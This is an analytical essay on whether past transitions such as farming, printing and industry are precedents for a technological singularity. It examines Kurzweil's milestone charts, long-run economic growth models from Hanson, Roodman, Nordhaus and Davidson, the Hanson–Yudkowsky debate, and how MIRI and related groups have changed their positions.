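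In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, David Wood describes critics who reason that humanity survived speech, writing, printing and the steam engine, and will therefore survive AI too. He considers this argument flawed and a form of denial, like the belief that someone could always pull out the power cord. He thinks people who fear that machines will displace them welcome any argument that lets them change the subject.

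Wood says more about the critics' motives than about their reasoning, and a frightened person can still have a good argument. This one is flawed because only survivors can draw up such a list. Our ancestors got through every threshold on it, and this would be true whether such thresholds were usually safe or usually deadly. The survival of the species is also a low standard. Ancient DNA suggests that when farmers reached Britain, they replaced most of the hunter-gatherers living there.

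### Shalizi's case for the industrial revolution

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made probably the best-known case for a past singularity in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He introduced it as a "semi-crank pet notion". "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'", he wrote, and he thought it was over by the end of 1918. He went through what people expect of a singularity and found all of it in the nineteenth century:

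- Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it far.
- Human life changed in profound and disorienting ways, including how people thought and organised themselves.
- The old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control arose, namely markets and bureaucracies.
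- Those systems kept expanding and drawing in more of the world.

Shalizi then asked why science fiction still puts the singularity in the future when it is so plainly visible in the past. He suggested that people understand an age only when it is nearly over.

A writer for The New Atlantis admired the post but replied that if people can debate whether a singularity has occurred, it can't be the one its believers hope for. That may be right about the believers' hopes, but it is a poor test of whether a singularity happened. People in the nineteenth century noticed railways and factories. They just didn't call the change a "singularity", and Kelly would say they were also too close to it to see the whole of it.

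The economist Brad DeLong, who reprints Shalizi's post, writes that even in the oldest professions, the rhythm of working life is now almost unrecognisable compared with that of our ancestors. He divides the history into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns people are likely to live by. By his account, much of the change came after 1918, Shalizi's end date.

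### Four marks of a singularity

The various definitions of the singularity suggest four features to look for in these earlier events: people could not foresee the result, nobody could undo it, the change was fast enough for one person to see much of it within a lifetime, and it brought an agent more intelligent than humans.

| Event | Unforeseeable | Irreversible | Fast within a lifetime | More intelligent agent |
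|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Almost certainly | Yes, though some communities gave it up | No | No |
| Writing | Probably | Yes, though Greece lost it for centuries | No | No |
| Printing | Partly | Yes | Yes, in Europe | No |
| Industry | Largely | Yes, so far | Yes, in many countries | No |

**Farming.** People in the Middle East were cultivating cereals by roughly 11,000 years ago. Wild wheat and barley scatter their seeds when ripe, whereas farmed varieties hold on to them and depend on people to sow them. Archaeologists can follow this change in ancient grains, and it seems to have taken two or three thousand years. Farming then took about 2,500 years to spread from what is now Turkey to Britain, so no single farmer can have seen much of either change.

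The first farmers left no record of what they expected, but they probably did not foresee cities, taxes or dieting. Fabius Maximus reprints a joke by Pat Mathews in which a shaman of 9,000 years ago has a vision of people who have all the meat, fat and sweet things they can eat, but who regard this as a terrible problem and work hard to look lean. The chief tells him he has been eating too many strange mushrooms. DeLong's twelve-year-old had the reverse difficulty when she had to describe her day in a letter to people who lived before farming. She wrote one paragraph, about an iPod and a friend in a minivan, then gave up, saying it couldn't be done.

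Some communities abandoned farming. In parts of Britain, people seem to have largely stopped growing cereals after a few centuries and relied on herding and wild plants. But the whole world could not go back, because farming soon supported far more people than hunting and gathering could feed.

**Writing.** The earliest known texts, from Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BC, are mostly accounts of grain, beer, animals and labour. They give no sign that the inventors of writing had any great purpose beyond bookkeeping, and scribes apparently took about six hundred years to start using the system for literature. Societies can also lose writing. The Greeks stopped writing when the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC and did not start again for about four hundred years, though other societies kept the skill.

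**Printing.** Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450. By 1500, printers were working in more than 200 European towns and had produced millions of books, so someone born in 1440 could have seen most of this. In China, where people had printed from carved wooden blocks for centuries, the effects seem to have been more gradual. This suggests that the speed of change depended on the society as well as the technology.

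People foresaw some of the consequences of the printing press. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get the Church's approval before publishing anything, so he evidently expected trouble. But two years later, Martin Luther was surprised by how quickly printers spread his criticisms of the Church across Germany. Very probably no one in 1450 expected the press to help divide western Christianity.

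The best evidence that people did not foresee the industrial revolution is that Thomas Malthus, an expert living through it, argued in 1798 that population growth would keep pushing the poor back towards bare subsistence. This was a reasonable summary of earlier history, but it stopped being true in England over the next century.

IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* describes a chart of productivity that rises very slowly from the dawn of humanity until around 1750 and then shoots almost straight up. The article attributes the jump to capitalism and objects that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. This objection concerns the cause of the change rather than its size.

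The early industrial revolution took several generations in Britain, but later change came faster. Fabius Maximus gives the example of Bat Masterson, who was born on a primitive farm in 1853, became a gunfighter and lawman in the Wild West, and died in 1921 as a sportswriter in a New York with telephones, cars and electric power. By contrast, he thinks a housewife from a 1957 television show could step into 2017 and adapt easily. Perhaps half of the world's people now eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser, so a society could abandon industry only by letting a large part of its population starve.

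### Why the fourth mark fails

Farming fed more people, writing helped them remember, printing helped them share what they knew, and industry gave them far more physical power, but people did the thinking throughout.

Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies are the best candidates for an earlier superintelligence. A market can combine information that no single trader has, and a ministry can carry out plans too large for any one official to follow. But neither is a superintelligence. A bureaucracy that needs a theorem proved has to find a mathematician. Shalizi himself wrote that these systems, though they calculate ceaselessly, "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He described a civilisation changing beyond prediction, but the change was not a technological singularity because no superintelligence caused it.

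Speech is a harder case than any of the four. Humans who could talk were probably better at thinking than their ancestors who couldn't, so the arrival of speech may have involved a more intelligent agent. This is close to Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans. But nobody knows when speech began or how long it took to develop, and estimates run to many thousands of generations. Speech therefore comes nearest to meeting the fourth mark but is one of the slowest precedents, while the fast ones involved no new kind of mind.

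These events are less reassuring as precedents because they lack the fourth mark. Factories and printing presses caused a great deal of harm, but people could study the harm and respond with factory laws or rival pamphlets, because nothing else was better at planning than they were. They might not have this advantage over a superintelligence. But the industrial revolution shows that an upheaval can be very large and mostly unforeseen without any superhuman mind, so an upheaval caused by AI would not be enough to show that a singularity had begun.

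### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil tried to fit the precedents into a single pattern with a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the years from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each marked step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The early gaps were hundreds of millions of years or more, the gap between farming and the wheel was several thousand, and the gap between the telephone and the computer was several decades.

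The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already questioned this kind of evidence in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), where he asked whether such trends were real or whether people were choosing milestones arbitrarily and then connecting the dots. Kurzweil's events included the appearance of mammals, primates and humans, but the biologist PZ Myers pointed out that one could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows. Myers said that cows kept up with us for the first few billion years of the chart, and asked whether they were also "on course to the Singularity" (quoted in Other Side Reflections, *Is the Singularity Near?*, 2011).

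A historian of cattle could list the first cells, animals, mammals, hoofed mammals and ruminants, and could probably make the gaps between them shrink too. The chart follows our branch of the tree of life because we drew it, and nothing in the biology makes that branch the main one. Myers's objection seems decisive against the older part of the chart but weaker against the last 10,000 years. Farming and industry have changed the whole planet, including the lives of cattle, so a neutral observer would probably include both.

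Kurzweil replied to the charge of arbitrary choice by plotting events from fifteen lists by different sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. These points also scattered around a straight line, which is good evidence that he had not picked events to suit his theory. But it doesn't answer Myers, because all fifteen lists were written by humans explaining how humans came to exist. The lists were also all modern, so looking back from about the same date could have biased them in the same way.

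The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the record of notable events does appear to converge on a singularity in the twenty-first century, but he warned readers not to trust such plots too much. Like Sandberg, he suspected that memory is biased towards recent events, which could create an illusion of acceleration. If people remember ten great events from the last 100 years, ten from the 200 years before that, and ten from the 400 years before that, the average gaps will be 10, 20 and 40 years. History will then seem to be speeding up, even if equally important events occurred at a constant rate.

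### Why the chart always ends at "now"

Kelly's objection concerns the horizontal axis, which measures time backwards from the present. Four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, for example, are separated by gaps of 500, 250 and 125 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The line does not show which year the observer lives in.

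| Age of the event | Years until the next event | Date if the present is 2026 | Date if the present is 1526 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 500 | 1026 | 526 |
| 500 years | 250 | 1526 | 1026 |
| 250 years | 125 | 1776 | 1276 |
| 125 years | about 62 if the pattern continues | 1901 | 1401 |

Someone in 1526 who chose events in this way would have drawn exactly the same chart as someone in 2026, and would have concluded that history was rushing to a climax in 1526. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 with the same result. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point stands.)

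Kelly overstated this when he wrote that any graph on such axes will show a singularity at the present moment. If the events are exactly a century apart, the gap is always 100 years and the line is flat. The diagonal line comes partly from which events people choose and partly from the axes, since the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age. Recent events must therefore have short gaps, whereas old ones may have long gaps.

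The journalist Kevin Drum (2005) tested the chart in a post for *Washington Monthly*. He agreed with Kurzweil about AI in general, but noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. When he extended it to the previous month, it implied that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart, and he asked what had happened to them.

Kurzweil replied to him by email that nobody can validly extend a line on these axes into the future, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. He said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To project a trend, he said, one should use an ordinary time axis, as he did for the time it took people to adopt the telephone, television and the mobile phone.

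He is right about the axes, but if the chart only describes the past, it can't be a countdown, despite its title. The straight line also doesn't fit the exponential growth he usually argued for. If the gaps halved at regular intervals, the points would form a curve on these axes. A straight line like the one in the table means hyperbolic growth, with a final date that the person drawing the chart has set to today.

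In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also gave an example of a smooth curve with a real turning point. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and kept doubling, it mattered to only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million and kept doubling, which looked the same on a logarithmic graph but transformed the world. This is a fair point against Kelly's suggestion that every position on an exponential is alike. However, the turning point came from the number of people in the world who could use a network, which the curve doesn't show. Finding a similar threshold for AI would require comparing machines with human abilities, and a list of milestones doesn't do that.

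When Kelly reposted his essay twenty years later, he still called the singularity "an ongoing illusion". A reader objected that the important question was whether new forms of organisation would emerge, rather than how fast things were changing. In a comment that appears to be his, Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two, and granted that an abrupt transition could come "any day now".

### Modis's missing milestones

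One way around Kelly's problem is to fix the list of events, choose a curve, and wait to see whether new milestones occur when the curve predicts. Theodore Modis more or less did this. In 2002 he combined thirteen lists of milestones, one of them his own, into a "canonical" set. As Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* explains, he fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to this set and estimated that change had been fastest around 1990. He predicted that it would now slow down.

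Modis checked the forecast about twenty years later. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that an exponential trend would have predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. In a 2022 journal article, he said five were missing from the previous twenty years. By a milestone he meant something as important as the Internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

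This was a real test, and the exponential trend seems to have failed it, but Modis himself judged the result. A determined defender of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone for 2008, gene editing for 2015 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for 2018. All three arrived within about three years of the predicted dates. A critic could reply that they are less important than nuclear energy, but there is no agreed way to measure importance, which was Lanier's complaint about the original milestones.

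AI advanced rapidly after 2022. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis accepted it as the latest of fourteen milestones since people tamed fire, and rated it about as important as the Internet. If we date this milestone to 2022, it came four years after the last of the three that the exponential trend had predicted, and eleven years before the one that the logistic curve had predicted. The exponential trend still did poorly, with one milestone in place of three, but the logistic forecast doesn't look very good either.

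Modis kept the general shape of his curve and now expects the next milestone of comparable importance around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he again argues that the pace of change may soon begin to slow, and notes that the world's population growth rate has followed a similar bell-shaped curve.

This all depends on his rating of AI, which he made only a few years after the event. Nobody could have judged the steam engine fairly that soon. If AI turns out to be about as important as the Internet, his curve may still hold with some adjustment. But if AI becomes a superintelligence, it will have the fourth mark, which farming, writing, printing and industry all lacked. A curve fitted to the achievements of human minds would then be a poor guide to the date of the next milestone.

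## What economic history says about past and future jumps in growth

Economic growth is easier to measure than the importance of milestones, at least for recent centuries, and it has clearly sped up over the very long run. In 1998 Robin Hanson began to argue that it sped up in two sudden jumps, first with farming and then with industry, and that a third might follow. Other researchers have fitted a smooth, ever steeper curve to much the same figures.

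### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson uses the term *growth mode* for a period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. To find these modes, he needed estimates of world output from long before anyone kept statistics. He started with DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. Most people before about 1800 lived close to subsistence, so changes in the early output figures come almost entirely from population. Hanson kept DeLong's figures back to 10,000 BC and replaced the older ones with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

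*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fitted two models to this series. In the first, world output is the sum of several exponentials, so a fast-growing sector starts tiny and eventually outweighs the rest. The fit needed four exponentials. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the change to industry.

The second model, which Hanson preferred, combines an old sector x and a new sector y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the plain sum. Larger values of a make the switch sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

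| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unexplained, from 1730 | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

Both models had an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But they also had more adjustable constants, so some of the improvement was expected.

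As a check, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold. His preferred model has since overestimated growth. In that model, industry overtakes the older sector in 2020, when growth is halfway between the two sectors' rates, or nearly 6% a year. But output doubled over the 19 years to 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

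### A third jump of the same size

Hanson gave the extrapolation its best-known form in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), published in IEEE Spectrum's special issue. In the article's rounded figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years with farming and every 15 years with industry. Farming therefore made growth about 278 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If a third jump were as large as the first, the economy would double about every 20 days and grow more than 300,000-fold in a year. If the jump were as large as the second, the economy would double every three months and grow 16-fold in a year.

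The article gives a range of a week to a month, which does not follow from its other figures. That range would roughly fit a present doubling time of six years, so Hanson may have carried it over from his preferred model from 2000.

To guess when the jump might come, he counted how often the economy had doubled in each era. It doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so by this measure the next transition is already overdue. He also considered an earlier era, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. If the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, the next jump should come by around 2075.

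The range from 20 days to three months is based on only two past jumps. If the sizes of the jumps are independent draws from one distribution, a third has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two, so the range leaves out most of the possibilities. Even that calculation assumes that there will be a third jump and that it will resemble the others.

Hanson's own forecasts show how little the data constrain the answer. In June 1998 he told a mailing list that the next mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. An essay he published the same month reasoned from the supply and demand for investment and put fast growth about 150 years away, according to the summary in his list of non-academic publications. By May 2000 he estimated the doubling time at about two weeks, and in the December 2000 version of the paper he estimated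 it at days.

He also argued that only an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labour could transform the whole economy, because wages directly account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He thought even advanced nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US output. He had in mind brain emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains. An emulation would do the same work as the person, but factories could produce it by the million. New workers would take far less time to make than children take to raise and educate, and they would get cheaper as fast as computers do.

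Machines no more intelligent than people would be enough for this, so Hanson's singularity is an economic event that may or may not be a technological singularity in the sense used here. His formal model of such an economy also gave much slower growth than his extrapolation. In one version, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, which means the economy doubles every 18 months, rather than every few weeks as in the extrapolation.

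### The smooth reading

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer had offered a reason for growth to accelerate without any jumps:

1. Everyone has some chance of having a useful idea, and everyone else can then use it, so technology improves faster when there are more people.
2. While most people live near subsistence, better technology leads to more people and leaves average income much the same.
3. A larger population therefore grows faster. In Kremer's version, each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate.

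This is hyperbolic growth, and the model provides a mechanism for von Foerster's equation. Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and found that the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population until recently.

He also used a natural experiment, the rising seas that cut several regions off from each other around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World, the largest of these regions, had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. The theory predicts this ranking, and the comparison depends less on knowing exactly how many people lived in 5000 BC. But it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

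In 2020 David Roodman, an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, extended this approach from population to output and added random shocks. His series begins in 10,000 BC, with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but shocks constantly push it up or down, so a plague or a run of inventions affects output from then on. He estimates that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. This feedback is weaker than Kremer's but still strong enough for output to reach infinity at a finite date.

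Infinite output remained almost inevitable in Roodman's model even after he added chance, which he had hoped would make it avoidable. When he ran the fitted model forward from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never became infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

He did not believe the literal result and tested where the model failed. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low. This pattern suggests that growth changes more abruptly, and then stays steadier, than a smooth curve with random shocks allows.

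Roodman finds more generally that the instability comes from letting people invest in technology as they invest in factories. Standard growth models avoid predicting infinite output mainly because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology makes each unit twice as productive. Four times the output then funds four times the investment, so all four inputs triple in the next round and output rises ninefold.

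When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the same feedback produced an explosion followed by a collapse. He took the model's infinities as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Both readings depend on very weak figures for the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his series from DeLong, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Open Philanthropy quotes the compilers of one widely used set of population figures as admitting that they had occasionally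 pulled numbers out of the sky.

DeLong was less worried because nearly all the authorities agreed. The one exception he mentioned put the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure, a difference of three doublings. Hanson counted only about seven doublings in the whole farming era.

Smaller errors can also change whether growth appears to speed up. A common set of estimates puts the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed down.

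Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates, and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He was confident that growth accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. He concluded that there is less reason to expect another explosion than Kremer's curve suggests.

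The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were mostly noise, but drew a different conclusion. Discarding them removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbola predicts. He thought a few separate exponentials fit the better data after 1500 very badly. He also pointed out that a model with several modes has more constants to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

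This disagreement affects what growth we should expect by default. If growth is hyperbolic, acceleration is normal and the steady growth since about 1950 needs explaining, whereas on Hanson's reading growth stays steady until something new ends it. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster in the last two centuries than before, but leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. The evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

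### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming explosion in growth, using modern data, which are far better than the ancient figures. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year and asked what would have to be true for computers to cause it.

His answer depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs to production, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, producers can keep replacing labour with ever cheaper computing, and the fast-improving part of the economy comes to dominate. If it is below one, cheaper computing eventually stops mattering because labour and materials limit production.

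In one simulation he assumed an elasticity of 1.25, a constant supply of labour, and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then became extremely rapid after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but their wages rose ever faster because total income was growing so quickly.

Nordhaus then checked six signs, mostly in US data up to about 2015:

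| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
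| Statistics are missing rapid gains outside the computer industry | No sign of it |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income passed 80%. At the recent rate of increase, the US share would not reach 80% until about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

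The productivity results are good evidence that no explosion had begun by 2015, but the projected dates are less reliable. Nordhaus extended slow trends in a straight line, whereas the important changes in his own simulation come late and suddenly. He also noted that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. AI research is an attempt to raise it by making machines that can do what only people could do before. A commenter on the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, which discusses the published 2021 version, accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but noted that they use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The commenter would probably have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at under 50% on such economic arguments alone.

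Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought growth was more likely to slow. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he reported that US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. He attributed the faster growth before 1970 mainly to a cluster of inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, which changed nearly every part of life and could do so only once. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, and their boost to productivity lasted about ten years, until 2004. He forecast growth of 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

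Gordon's history is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology has been accelerating throughout. His forecast is weaker because it assumes that nothing as important as electricity will arrive by 2040, which the record can't establish.

### When the thing improving is the improver

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether figures like these are relevant at all. They debated the question again in person in 2011, and the collected exchange fills a long book.

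Yudkowsky objected that human brains had stayed essentially the same since well before farming began. Farming fed more people, and writing and printing let them share more, but none of these inventions redesigned the brain. An AI that improved its own design would change the inventor. Economic history is evidence of how fast output grows when the inventor's brain stays the same, but he saw no reason for those growth rates to hold once the inventor could redesign itself. He expected that a single project might go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours.

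Hanson preferred to reason with concepts that people had already tested on many cases. Nobody had observed "recursive self-improvement", so people could easily make the concept imply almost anything. He also denied that improving the improver was new, since better tools, schools and computers had all made researchers more productive while growth stayed steady. In his view, most progress comes from many small improvements made by people using a technology, and these spread through trade and imitation. He therefore expected the whole economy to share in a very fast transition, with no single machine leaving everyone else behind.

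Hanson is right that history includes feedback of this kind. In Kremer's theory, ideas support more people, who have more ideas. But this feedback adds more improvers, and a school or a computer makes each researcher better only up to a point. Natural selection did enlarge the brains of human ancestors during the hunting era, but very slowly. The output data don't cover minds that can keep redesigning themselves, so they can't be used to determine how fast Yudkowsky's process would go. They are more useful for judging who gets ahead. Even the industrial revolution, which gave Britain a large lead, took generations and spread to other countries.

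AI development since then has supported Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Several large companies have stayed fairly close together, spending enormous sums and selling their products widely, which looks more like what Hanson described. But the progress came from general learning methods. Hanson had thought copying the brain was more promising, and Yudkowsky was right that engineers might not need to copy it.

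### Models of AI-driven growth

Recent models try to represent AI's effects explicitly instead of relying on the historical pattern. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. In many standard models, growth becomes explosive once capital can substitute very well for labour. Output buys machines that do people's work, and the extra output buys more machines. This would restore the feedback loop that weakened when families stopped having more children as they got richer.

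The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one exponent can overturn this result. Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is the stock of machines. The exponent α then works like φ in the rule X′ = gX^φ, so output reaches infinity only if α is above 1. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

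The objection is correct about infinity, but the eventual slowdown may be a long way off. If α is 0.9 and the stock of machines starts out growing by 30% a year, it will still be growing by about 15% a year when it is a thousand times larger. By then the economy would have changed beyond recognition, even though it would never reach the mathematical singularity.

Other economists doubt that AI will take over enough work for any of this to matter soon. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would profitably take over about 5% of tasks and save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of around 0.7% for the decade. His arithmetic is compatible with Davidson's, because the two men differ mainly in how much human work they expect machines to do. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if AI could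 do nearly all of it.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, much as it had in the years before the pandemic, and growth in 2026 has not been dramatically different. The fitted models give considerably higher figures for 2026:

| Source | World growth per year |
|---|---|
| Observed | about 3% |
| Hanson, 15-year doubling | 4.7% |
| Hanson, preferred model of 2000 | about 6% |
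| Roodman, smooth curve ending in 2047 | about 9% |
| Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity | 20% |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% |

The growth rates for the two Hanson models and Roodman's curve follow from their published figures. Roodman's model allows for long runs of bad luck, so 3% growth does not refute it outright, but the gap between its curve and actual growth is widening. Growth of 3% is weaker evidence against separate growth modes, because growth in such a model stays ordinary until shortly before a jump. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, the economy begins to double every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

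American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, well above Gordon's forecast, though no faster than in several earlier booms. It is too soon to know how much of this came from AI, but AI's effect on investment is clearer. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that was spending on data centres, which raises output during construction whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

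A fast-growing sector can also have little visible effect on total growth for years. If an automated part of the economy grows by 70% a year but makes up only 1% of output, it adds 0.7 percentage points to growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. At 10% of output it would add seven points, and at that rate its share would take between four and five years to rise from 1% to 10%.

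## Who the Singularitarians became, 2013 to 2026

Few people called themselves Singularitarians after the Singularity Institute gave up its name in 2013. Their ideas spread much further without the label, but the people who held these ideas disagreed about whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Some of the first advocates now want governments to forbid it, while others think every delay causes deaths.

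| Group | Main aim | Is the singularity desirable? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt to work on superintelligence | Not until people know how to make it safe |
| Rationalists | More accurate beliefs and better decisions | Often yes in principle, but many fear the way it is coming |
| Effective altruists | Doing as much good as possible with limited money and time | No common view |
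| Kurzweil's optimists | Using fast-improving technology to solve problems and extend life | Yes |
| David Wood | Getting people to take human-level AI seriously before it exists | It could be wonderful or dreadful |
| Accelerationists | More powerful AI, quickly and with few restrictions | Yes, as soon as possible |

### The institute that changed sides

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, has changed its position the most. According to its website, its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI now considers human extinction the default outcome of building such AI. It wants AI development to stop altogether until someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to get a machine's goals to match human values.

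For about twenty years the institute treated this mainly as a technical problem. Its leaders grew pessimistic around 2020, and after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, they turned to addressing the public and policymakers. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The title states their thesis, provided the builders use anything like current methods. In a slightly milder statement the following May, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome".

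The institute is small for an organisation trying to stop a global industry. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured a matching grant of $1.6 million, but the target was $6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews had millions of views, though this doesn't show that viewers agreed with them. Some members of the US Congress told the institute that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

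This nearly reverses the Principles of 2000, in which Yudkowsky opposed bans even on technologies he expected to cause a war. But the institute has only postponed the old hope, since it wants the halt to end once alignment is solved. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether the institute might do better to speed up cognitive enhancement, such as mind uploading, than to campaign for a halt. Vinge had asked much the same question in 1993. Most newer campaigners lack this history. ControlAI, for example, never wanted to hasten the singularity. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* sets out its case for a ban.

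### Rationalists and effective altruists

Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, morality and AI attracted enough readers to support a forum, LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Its regulars call themselves rationalists, and many of them first took AI seriously because of those essays. The site's long 2013 survey drew about 1,600 responses, which gives a rough idea of the number of committed readers but not of total readership.

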